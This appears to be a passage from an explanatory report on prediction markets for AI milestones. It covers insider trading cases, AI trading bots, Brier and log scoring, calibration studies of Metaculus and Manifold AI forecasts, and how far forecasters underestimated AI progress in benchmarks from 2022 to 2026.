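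But insiders make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose Yes has a 50% chance and one trader in five knows the answer, while the rest are equally likely to buy Yes or No. Out of every hundred traders, 60 will buy Yes if the answer is Yes (the 20 insiders and half of the other 80), and 40 will buy it if the answer is No. So when someone buys Yes, there is a 60% chance that the answer is Yes, and anyone selling it should ask for at least 60 cents. The same applies to No. Ordinary traders pay 60 cents for something worth 50 to them, so some stop trading. If enough leave that insiders make up half of the traders, the price rises to 75 cents.

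Trading on a secret can also breach a duty to an employer and hurt people outside the market. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ten days before it was published, a Manifold user opened markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the May market from its starting price of 50% to 10%.

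People who had seen the statement then bought Yes. A few agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. Others filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that the price was a prank. One of Manifold's best traders was 95% sure that insiders were involved but uncertain about the release date. This trader put the chance at 55% and lost mana by betting on No for May.

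The nonprofit asked the market's creator to delete it, fearing that an early leak would spoil its work with the press. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information, and left the market up. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, waited until the statement was online before betting, and moved the price from 59% to 92%.

The market revealed some information, since 59% was far above the 10% that uninformed traders had given. But people who knew the answer had a reason to hide it while they bought. The public got a strong hint about a statement it would see a few days later anyway, while the nonprofit risked losing control of its announcement.

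The largest criminal case so far involving a technology company is about search data rather than an AI milestone. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer used an internal tool to see confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that the bets covered 25 outcomes in Google's annual list of popular searches. Fortune (2026) reported that one bet was on the singer d4vd being the year's most searched person, when Polymarket's price put the chance near zero.

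Polymarket accounts didn't require identification, but the trades were public, and a blockchain engineer who follows the site first noticed the pattern. In September 2026, the accused engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, not financial instruments, and that American law doesn't apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They also say the information had no commercial value to Google. If the first two arguments succeed, American prosecutors will find it harder to act against laboratory staff who bet offshore.

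Companies have been slow to adopt rules on betting in prediction markets. Semafor asked more than 100 firms in March, and few had explicit rules, according to its *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). OpenAI was an exception and had banned using its confidential information for such bets. Google told CBS News that using confidential information to bet was "a serious breach of our policies". Apple restricted its employees' participation in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

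Exchanges also look for insiders. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff check suspicious bettors against social media and employment records. This may catch an employee who bets directly, but a friend with no visible link to the company is much harder to find.

For the IQ bet, the most obvious insider is Maxim Lott, who has the private questions and sees the scores first. A laboratory's staff couldn't run the offline test, but they could give an unreleased model the public Mensa Norway puzzles and learn roughly how good it was. Some of them could also influence the release date, and moving a launch from January to December could change the outcome of a contract with a 31 December deadline.

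### AI systems as traders

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people, and some of them trade. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026, when Metaculus tested 173 bots on 297 questions.

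Some people still forecast better than the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer comparison. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

An AI model can match professional forecasters without beating a market. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported parity on a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with elite human ones. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone improved on that price. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse than they would have by copying it, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. The superforecasters' median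 was one of the two that came closest.

That can be true even if an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, as a startup founder said in a story in Astral Codex Ten. A benchmark counts every question, including those already priced accurately, while a trading bot can look through hundreds of markets a week and bet only where the price seems wrong. It may also bet before anyone else has reacted to the news. The founder said that this AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and that similar ones were starting to compete for the rest.

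Cheap research could help most in neglected markets. When Alexander tried one AI forecaster, an answer based on 212 sources took five minutes and cost $8. The expected gain of $37 in the Olympiad example was poor pay for an evening's work, but it would easily cover an $8 forecast. Bots could correct many small errors that people leave alone, such as a price that depends on one old order or a set of year brackets whose prices add up to 232%.

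Trading bots can't solve every problem, though. A bot's money is locked up for just as long as a person's, and a bot without inside knowledge still loses to an employee who knows the release date. Bots built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them could be little better evidence than one bot's estimate.

For a trader to profit, someone also has to lose. Alexander expects that bots will eventually compete for the money of careless sports fans, but AI milestone markets have few careless bettors. If only $30 is on offer at a wrong price, the first bot takes the profit and leaves none for a second. An exchange or sponsor that wanted good prices on AI milestones would probably have to fund standing orders that better-informed traders could profit from.

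## Calibration of resolved AI questions

Scoring resolved questions is the most direct way to measure how accurate AI forecasts have been. Metaculus's AI forecasts did better than guessing 50% on every question, but worse than its forecasts on other subjects. Manifold's AI markets predicted outcomes poorly when they were new and much better just before they resolved. Many AI questions depend on the same few events, so even a long record contains less evidence than it seems to, and nobody can yet say with confidence that AI milestones given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

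### Scoring five forecasts

If pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 when the answer is Yes and 0 when it is No, the Brier score over N questions is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The five forecasts below are invented, but the outcomes are real. Each question asks whether any AI model would reach the result by the end of 2025.

| Result | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
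| Above 130 on Mensa Norway | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Above 140 on Mensa Norway | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Above 120 on the offline test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Above 130 on the offline test | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 98th percentile on a supervised Mensa test | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.67, so the Brier score is 0.67/5, or 0.134. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from one bad miss, the 30% forecast for a score above 140, because squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones.

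Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would worsen that to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster averages 0.21 on questions where the chance really is 70%, and can only do better on questions with more predictable answers.

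### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 31 of 100 AI questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who gave every question a 31% chance is perfectly calibrated. That holds even if 30 of the questions looked promising and 24 of those resolved Yes, compared with only 7 of the other 70.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Skill score |
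|---|---|---|
| 31% on every question | 0.214 | 0 |
| 80% on the promising 30, 10% on the rest | 0.111 | 0.48 |
| 60% on the promising 30, 20% on the rest | 0.130 | 0.39 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 31% of the events happened, but is no help in deciding which milestones to prepare for. The third is badly calibrated but much more useful, because readers who knew this forecaster's habits could treat 60% as 80% and 20% as 10%, which would give them the second forecaster's numbers.

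The skill score in the last column compares a forecaster with someone who knows only the base rate b, the share of questions that resolve Yes:

Skill score = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b))

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and a forecaster who does no better than the base rate gets 0.

Real markets show the same difference. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* found that prices on professional basketball closely matched the teams' win rates but had high Brier scores, because many games are hard to predict. Election markets had very low Brier scores but were less well calibrated. Five months before the outcome, their prices differed from the actual frequencies by about 7 percentage points on average.

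### Scoring a range of dates

A forecast of when a model will pass an IQ of 130 is a distribution over dates, so there is no single probability to put into the Brier formula. Metaculus uses a log score instead. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, it is

Log score = ln f(x)

where x is the date when the event happened and f(x) is how densely the forecast had packed probability around that date. On a scale where a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1, a flat forecast scores ln 1 = 0, so any positive score beats it.

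If a question covers ten years, a flat forecast puts 10% on each year. A forecaster who spread 40% evenly over the year that turned out to be right had four times the flat density and scores ln 4, about 1.39. One who spread 5% over that year had half the flat density and scores ln 0.5, about −0.69. A narrow forecast scores well if it is right but very badly if it is wrong, so Metaculus keeps a little probability on every date to limit how far one confident miss can lower a forecaster's score.

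### Metaculus's record up to 2023

The first study of this record, from July 2021, covered all 259 AI questions on Metaculus. Of these, 64 had resolved in a usable form: 41 yes-or-no questions, 16 about a number and 7 about a date. To avoid counting forecasts made once the answer was obvious, the study used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

On the yes-or-no questions, the Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. However, the forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and only 11 did. The numeric forecasts did worse. Only 2 of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about 8 should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly only about once in 500 tries. The forecasters were too sure of their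 numbers, though they guessed too high as often as too low.

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its own AI forecasts. Critics had described them as close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237, which Metaculus said came from a small subset of the questions. Its staff scored all 64 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by then, which had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. These were not the same 64 questions as in the 2021 study. The staff also scored 88 questions about numbers and dates.

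| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 number and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result away from 50%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a forecast distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts at very closely spaced thresholds and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both Brier scores and CRPS. The Community Prediction beat the no-information forecast by 17% on yes-or-no questions and by 44% on numbers and dates, so the site's forecasters had some knowledge of AI, which showed most when they could give a whole distribution.

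Metaculus also simulated the effect of luck and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That share is probably too high, because the simulation used each question's average forecast over time as the probability of Yes. A comment on *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* explains the problem with a coin flip. A market on heads stands at 50% before the flip, and at 100% afterwards if the coin lands heads. Its average is 75%, but markets with that average always resolve Yes. If the simulation resolves a quarter of them No, the simulated crowd scores worse than a calibrated crowd would, and the real crowd looks better by comparison.

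In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. The Metaculus Prediction's average log score when these questions closed to new forecasts was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved number and date questions on the site (higher is better). About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly across a question's range.

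If these scores use natural logarithms, as Metaculus's current ones do, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability density on the right answer as a flat forecast would have, since e^0.701 is about 2. The site-wide figure corresponds to nearly nine times as much. Prieto suggests that the AI questions were harder or attracted less careful work. The question writer's choice of range could also explain part of the gap. If everyone knows a result will fall in a particular tenth of the range, a flat forecast over that tenth scores ln 10, or 2.3, without any further insight.

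Accuracy in the tournament was no worse on longer forecasts, up to about two years, and no better on questions with more forecasters. Forecasters showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because their errors on different kinds of question cancelled out. They expected too little progress on benchmarks, too much progress in computing hardware, and too many research papers.

All three studies are now dated. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when far fewer people followed AI closely. The forecasters on these sites and the methods AI companies use have both changed since then.

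### Figures from 2025 and 2026

A search found no AI-only calibration figures from these years for Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi. Across all subjects, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for Metaculus's Community Prediction on 568 questions. That is far better than the 0.207 on AI, but the two studies cover different years and may have used forecasts from different points before the questions resolved.

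*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest recent study of the real-money exchanges, also leaves AI out. It uses 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and sorts the Kalshi contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment. Polymarket contracts on technology launches fall into a large "Other" group, for which the study reports no separate results.

Le's results show why the calibration of prices on other subjects can't be assumed to hold for AI. When a political contract on Kalshi cost 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time, compared with about 69% for weather events at the same price. Le measures such differences by estimating a slope b for each subject and each length of time before the outcome. If prices aren't biased towards Yes or No overall, the real odds are the market's odds raised to the power b. For politics a week before the outcome,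 b was about 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 2.33^1.83 is about 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Roughly half of the variation between the estimated slopes may be noise, so such corrections shouldn't be treated as accurate to the percentage point, especially for a subject that Le didn't measure.

The newest AI-only figures come from Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* scores 4,215 resolved markets tagged "ai", of which 31.8% resolved Yes. It compares each market's price at three points in its life with the final outcome.

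| Topic | Markets | Skill three days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Large language models | 316 | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| American politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

AI markets were somewhat harder to predict than political ones early on, but nearly as predictable at the end. Markets about OpenAI did better than AI markets in general, perhaps because many are about launches and staff changes that companies announce or journalists report in advance.

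These figures are provisional. The analysis excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders in total, but nobody could have known either fact when a market was new. When a reader pointed this out, the author agreed and decided to take the post down and rework it. The correction could change the early scores in particular. The figures are also skill scores, which combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so they don't show how often AI events priced at 70% happened.

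### Many questions, few surprises

One breakthrough can settle many AI questions at once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, raised the top scores on both the Mensa Norway test and the offline test in November 2025. A forecaster who expected no such model would have been wrong about several IQ thresholds, and probably about mathematics and programming benchmarks too. These would appear as separate errors in a table of forecasting scores, although they all came from the same mistaken expectation.

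Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a linked set is worth. If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.1 between questions, 64 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, since 64/(1 + 63 × 0.1) = 64/7.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for Metaculus's AI questions, but even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 64 to the equivalent of only about 15.

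The claim that Metaculus's AI forecasts clearly beat 50% depends on how many of the questions are independent. A calibrated crowd that always forecast 71% would have a Brier score of about 0.206, close to the actual score, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 per question. With 64 independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.19/√64, or about 0.024. The lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% forecast is then nearly two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of skill. With nine independent questions, the standard error is 0.063 and the lead could easily be luck.

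The thesis *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) analyzed 188,509 Polymarket markets and grouped those on the same event, which made the margins of error much wider. Its main finding, that prices are too close to 50%, still held, but results for two time horizons were no longer statistically significant. Grouping matters much more in a sample of only 64 markets.

Linked questions can also put the wrong forecaster at the top of a ranking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of questions that all depend on who wins an election. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win, and answers every question accordingly, will beat a careful forecaster who allows for both outcomes half the time. The same strategy works in an AI tournament for someone who assumes that a breakthrough will come, or that none will, so the forecaster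 with the best record after a remarkable year may have been overconfident about a breakthrough.

### Fast arrivals resolve first

A question with a deadline can resolve Yes early, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes. A sample of only resolved questions will therefore overrepresent milestones that were reached quickly.

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 AI milestones a 30% chance of happening within ten years, with that chance spread evenly over the decade. After two years, about six milestones will have happened and the other 94 questions will still be open. Every resolved question will have resolved Yes, so the 30% forecasts will seem far too low, with a Brier score of 0.49. After ten years, about 30 questions will have resolved Yes and 70 No, and the same forecasts will score 0.21 and look perfectly calibrated.

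The 2021 study had this problem. When open questions were counted, the forecasts looked slightly too fast, if anything. Forecasters had given five questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the study, and only two of them had. The resolved questions alone suggested that AI was moving faster than the forecasts, because seven of Metaculus's 41 AI date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected.

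Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in tests of AI forecasters. In one set of past questions, knowing that a question had resolved by the time of the test was enough to determine the answer for at least 10% of them. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed. For AI milestones, that means grading a question after its original deadline, even if the event happened years earlier. This is fair, but it excludes most of the recent evidence.

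Metaculus has a related scoring rule. When a question resolves early, the remaining time until its planned close counts as zero in a forecaster's average score. An early resolution can only be Yes, so without this rule forecasters could improve their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

The opposite problem affects rare events. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a ten-year record will usually favour the forecaster who is wrong. A forecaster who dismisses the possibility of every AI breakthrough can also look good for years.

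### When someone takes the price

Measured accuracy depends heavily on how long before resolution the forecast was recorded. Manifold's skill scores for 4,215 AI markets, converted to Brier scores using the base rate of 31.8%, give about 0.18 three days after opening, 0.15 at the midpoint and 0.08 three days before resolution. An exchange that published only the last figure could call its AI prices excellent, even though its prices months earlier were little more accurate than the base rate.

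Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.058 for Polymarket over about 90,000 predictions, measured 12 hours before the outcome. This score doesn't measure how accurate prices were six months earlier, which a company planning for a new AI model needs to know. On Manifold, prices in newly opened markets of all kinds that took a year to resolve gave almost no information beyond the base rate.

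An AI market may still be uncertain shortly before it resolves. The day before OpenAI announced its gold-medal score in July 2025, the public had no report of it, and the Yudkowsky–Christiano market was still far from certain. By contrast, when a contract is about the top score at the end of the month, traders can usually see the answer on the leaderboard the day before. A record that includes many of these leaderboard contracts will look good for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

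### Easy questions and low base rates

The mix of questions can make one site's Brier score look better than another's even when neither has better forecasters. If an exchange splits a milestone into ten equally likely year brackets and sells a contract on each, someone who knows nothing about AI can forecast 10% for every bracket. One contract will resolve Yes and nine will resolve No, so the Brier score will be (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or 0.09. By the rule of thumb that Marginal Revolution quotes, a score below 0.1 is "great".

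*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sets a different standard. It describes a Brier score of 0.20 as good and says that crowds on prediction markets often achieve 0.12 to 0.18. No single score is good for every set of questions, because near-certainties are much easier to forecast than close calls. Metaculus's 0.207 on AI questions is worse than 0.058, but it could represent more skill if the AI questions were hard enough.

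It is fairer to compare sites on the same questions. wasabipesto's *Calibration City* describes a project that matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and gave more credit to those that were right earlier. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 percentage points of the outcome, equivalent to an individual Brier score of 0.09 or less. No site was best on every subject. One of the project's funders doubted that short, closed markets were a good guide to long-running questions about AI, and wasabipesto agreed that past performance might not carry over.

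### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose forecasters say 70%, and someone suspects that the real figure is 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about 150 independent questions:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 152

Of 152 events forecast at 70%, about 106 would happen if the forecasts were calibrated and about 122 if the real chance were 80%. With only 100 questions, a researcher would fail to detect the difference about four times in ten.

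All of those questions need forecasts near 70%. If one question in ten has such a forecast, the researcher needs about 1,500 resolved questions in total, more than twenty times the 64 in Metaculus's analysis. Manifold has that many AI markets, but they would not be enough if their outcomes were correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, any number of markets would provide at most ten independent tests, so adding a hundred more contracts on the next benchmark score would barely help.

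Measuring calibration would require questions that cover different kinds of progress over many years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a systematic record of each forecaster's accuracy. This would produce results much sooner than waiting for AGI, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The IQ questions could contribute a few data points, but if progress was unexpectedly fast or slow, forecasts for thresholds of 130, 140 and 150 on the same test would mostly be wrong in the same direction.

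## Did forecasters expect AI progress to be too slow?

Forecasters have often expected AI progress to be too slow, but not consistently enough that shifting every forecast toward faster progress would fix the errors. In 2022, experts and superforecasters gave low odds to several results that AI had reached by 2025. A different group later predicted most of 2025's benchmark scores quite well, and some traders that year expected too much progress. Several prominent forecasts for 2026 have again been too low.

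### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics took part from June to October 2022. The organiser wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. These are the chances each group had given to four AI results that came true.

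| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. At about the same time, Yudkowsky gave Olympiad gold a 16% chance, which was closer to the result than either group's forecast for Olympiad gold.

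If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' figures. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If a gold-medal score had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. On both the AI and climate questions, experts were more optimistic about their own field than superforecasters were. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups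 were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. Both methods work well for rare events and things that change slowly, which many of the 38 questions were about. This doesn't mean that either method would have predicted gold at the Olympiad.

### The 2025 survey

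From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. In the last column below, a figure under 100% means that forecasters expected too little progress.

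| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
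| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though partly by luck for FrontierMath. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast of about 11%, roughly 30 points below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards gave a median of about 50%, roughly 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was so accurate because it combined the two groups.

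Old starting values explain some of the other errors. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The starting figure for revenue was also too low because it used OpenAI's sales from August, and a better figure for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting revenue. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

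On SWE-bench Verified, a high starting value may have led respondents to expect too much progress. Some based their forecasts on o3's reported 72%, which AI Digest refused to count because it was the best of five attempts. Others forecast a score close to the maximum, noting that scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

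The survey also covered risk and public opinion, where respondents erred in both directions. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. But respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to call it the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%.

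### What traders expected

The tournament and the survey involved no trading, so neither produced a price. They still matter for prediction markets because traders read such forecasts and some of the forecasters also bet. Manifold opened markets that copied the AI Digest questions, so readers can check whether traders did better.

Manifold traders made the same mistakes in early 2025, overestimating scores on two benchmarks. In February, traders in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more, and only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%, which contained the result. The prices imply a median of about 56%, even further above the result than the survey's forecasts after o3. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, traders gave a 58% chance to a score of at least 85%. The implied median was about 86%,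 and the result was 80.9%. These versions of the markets had only 14 and 15 traders, so they are weak evidence about what a large market would have done.

Traders corrected the second forecast as the year went on. By October, the probability of the correct range, 75% to 85%, was 59% in a version of the SWE-bench market with 51 traders, according to Manifold. The result was much easier to forecast with less than three months left.

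Forecasters on Metaculus were even more optimistic about this benchmark. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), the median forecast from ten people in February was 94.2%, with a lower quartile of 90.5%. Another group of 13, in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), expected a score of 90% by September 2025. Even combined, the models in Epoch AI's own tests had solved only 87% of the problems by the end of 2025.

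### A breakthrough before the earliest likely date

Forecasters expected slower progress than occurred in Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question about ARC-AGI-1 that opened in July 2024. The median forecast was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. That was 18 months before the median and six months before the lower quartile.

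Only four people had made a forecast, so this isn't strong evidence about Metaculus as a whole. It also isn't independent of the FrontierMath result, because the same announcement showed that the ARC forecast was far too late and the early FrontierMath forecasts were far too low.

### The bet on slow progress

In 2022, two AI researchers offered to bet up to $1,000 that progress would be slow. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

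- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- a training run for one model that used more than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy;
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator;
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt at each;
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away reliably, at close to human speed;
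- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered an even-odds bet that they would win if no more than one of these happened before 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, in which the other side would risk $3,000 to win $1,000. Two people agreed to bet.

The list made the bet riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it may have seemed. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance, the chance of AI reaching two or more would be about 50%. They therefore had to be right that nearly all the milestones were unlikely. The milestones were also quite different, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't win them the bet if AI passed the written tests.

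Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, at least two years before the deadline. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his forecasts of AI had been too slow and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

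The market's price doesn't show what traders thought in 2022. In February 2025, more than a year after both men had conceded, 17 traders still put the men's chance of winning at 8%. Barnett had mentioned that they could win if companies stopped publishing scores on the benchmarks. Locked-up mana may also explain some of the 8%.

Losing this bet also doesn't prove that AGI is near. Barnett and Besiroglu were responding to someone who had given a more than 30% chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years. As a commenter pointed out, someone with that view might reasonably have refused an even bet on the milestones. Barnett believed that AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it transformed the economy, so he could lose the bet without abandoning that belief.

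### Forecasts for 2026 so far

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January. One was for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale. That score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The record had risen by 20 points in just under a year, about a third faster than the earlier trend.

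Cotra's forecast for software tasks soon looked too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. This length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and it was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two more doublings would bring it to about 19 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

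The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which is harder to dismiss as noise. By June, traders on Manifold gave a 96% chance that the figure would pass 20 hours by the end of the year.

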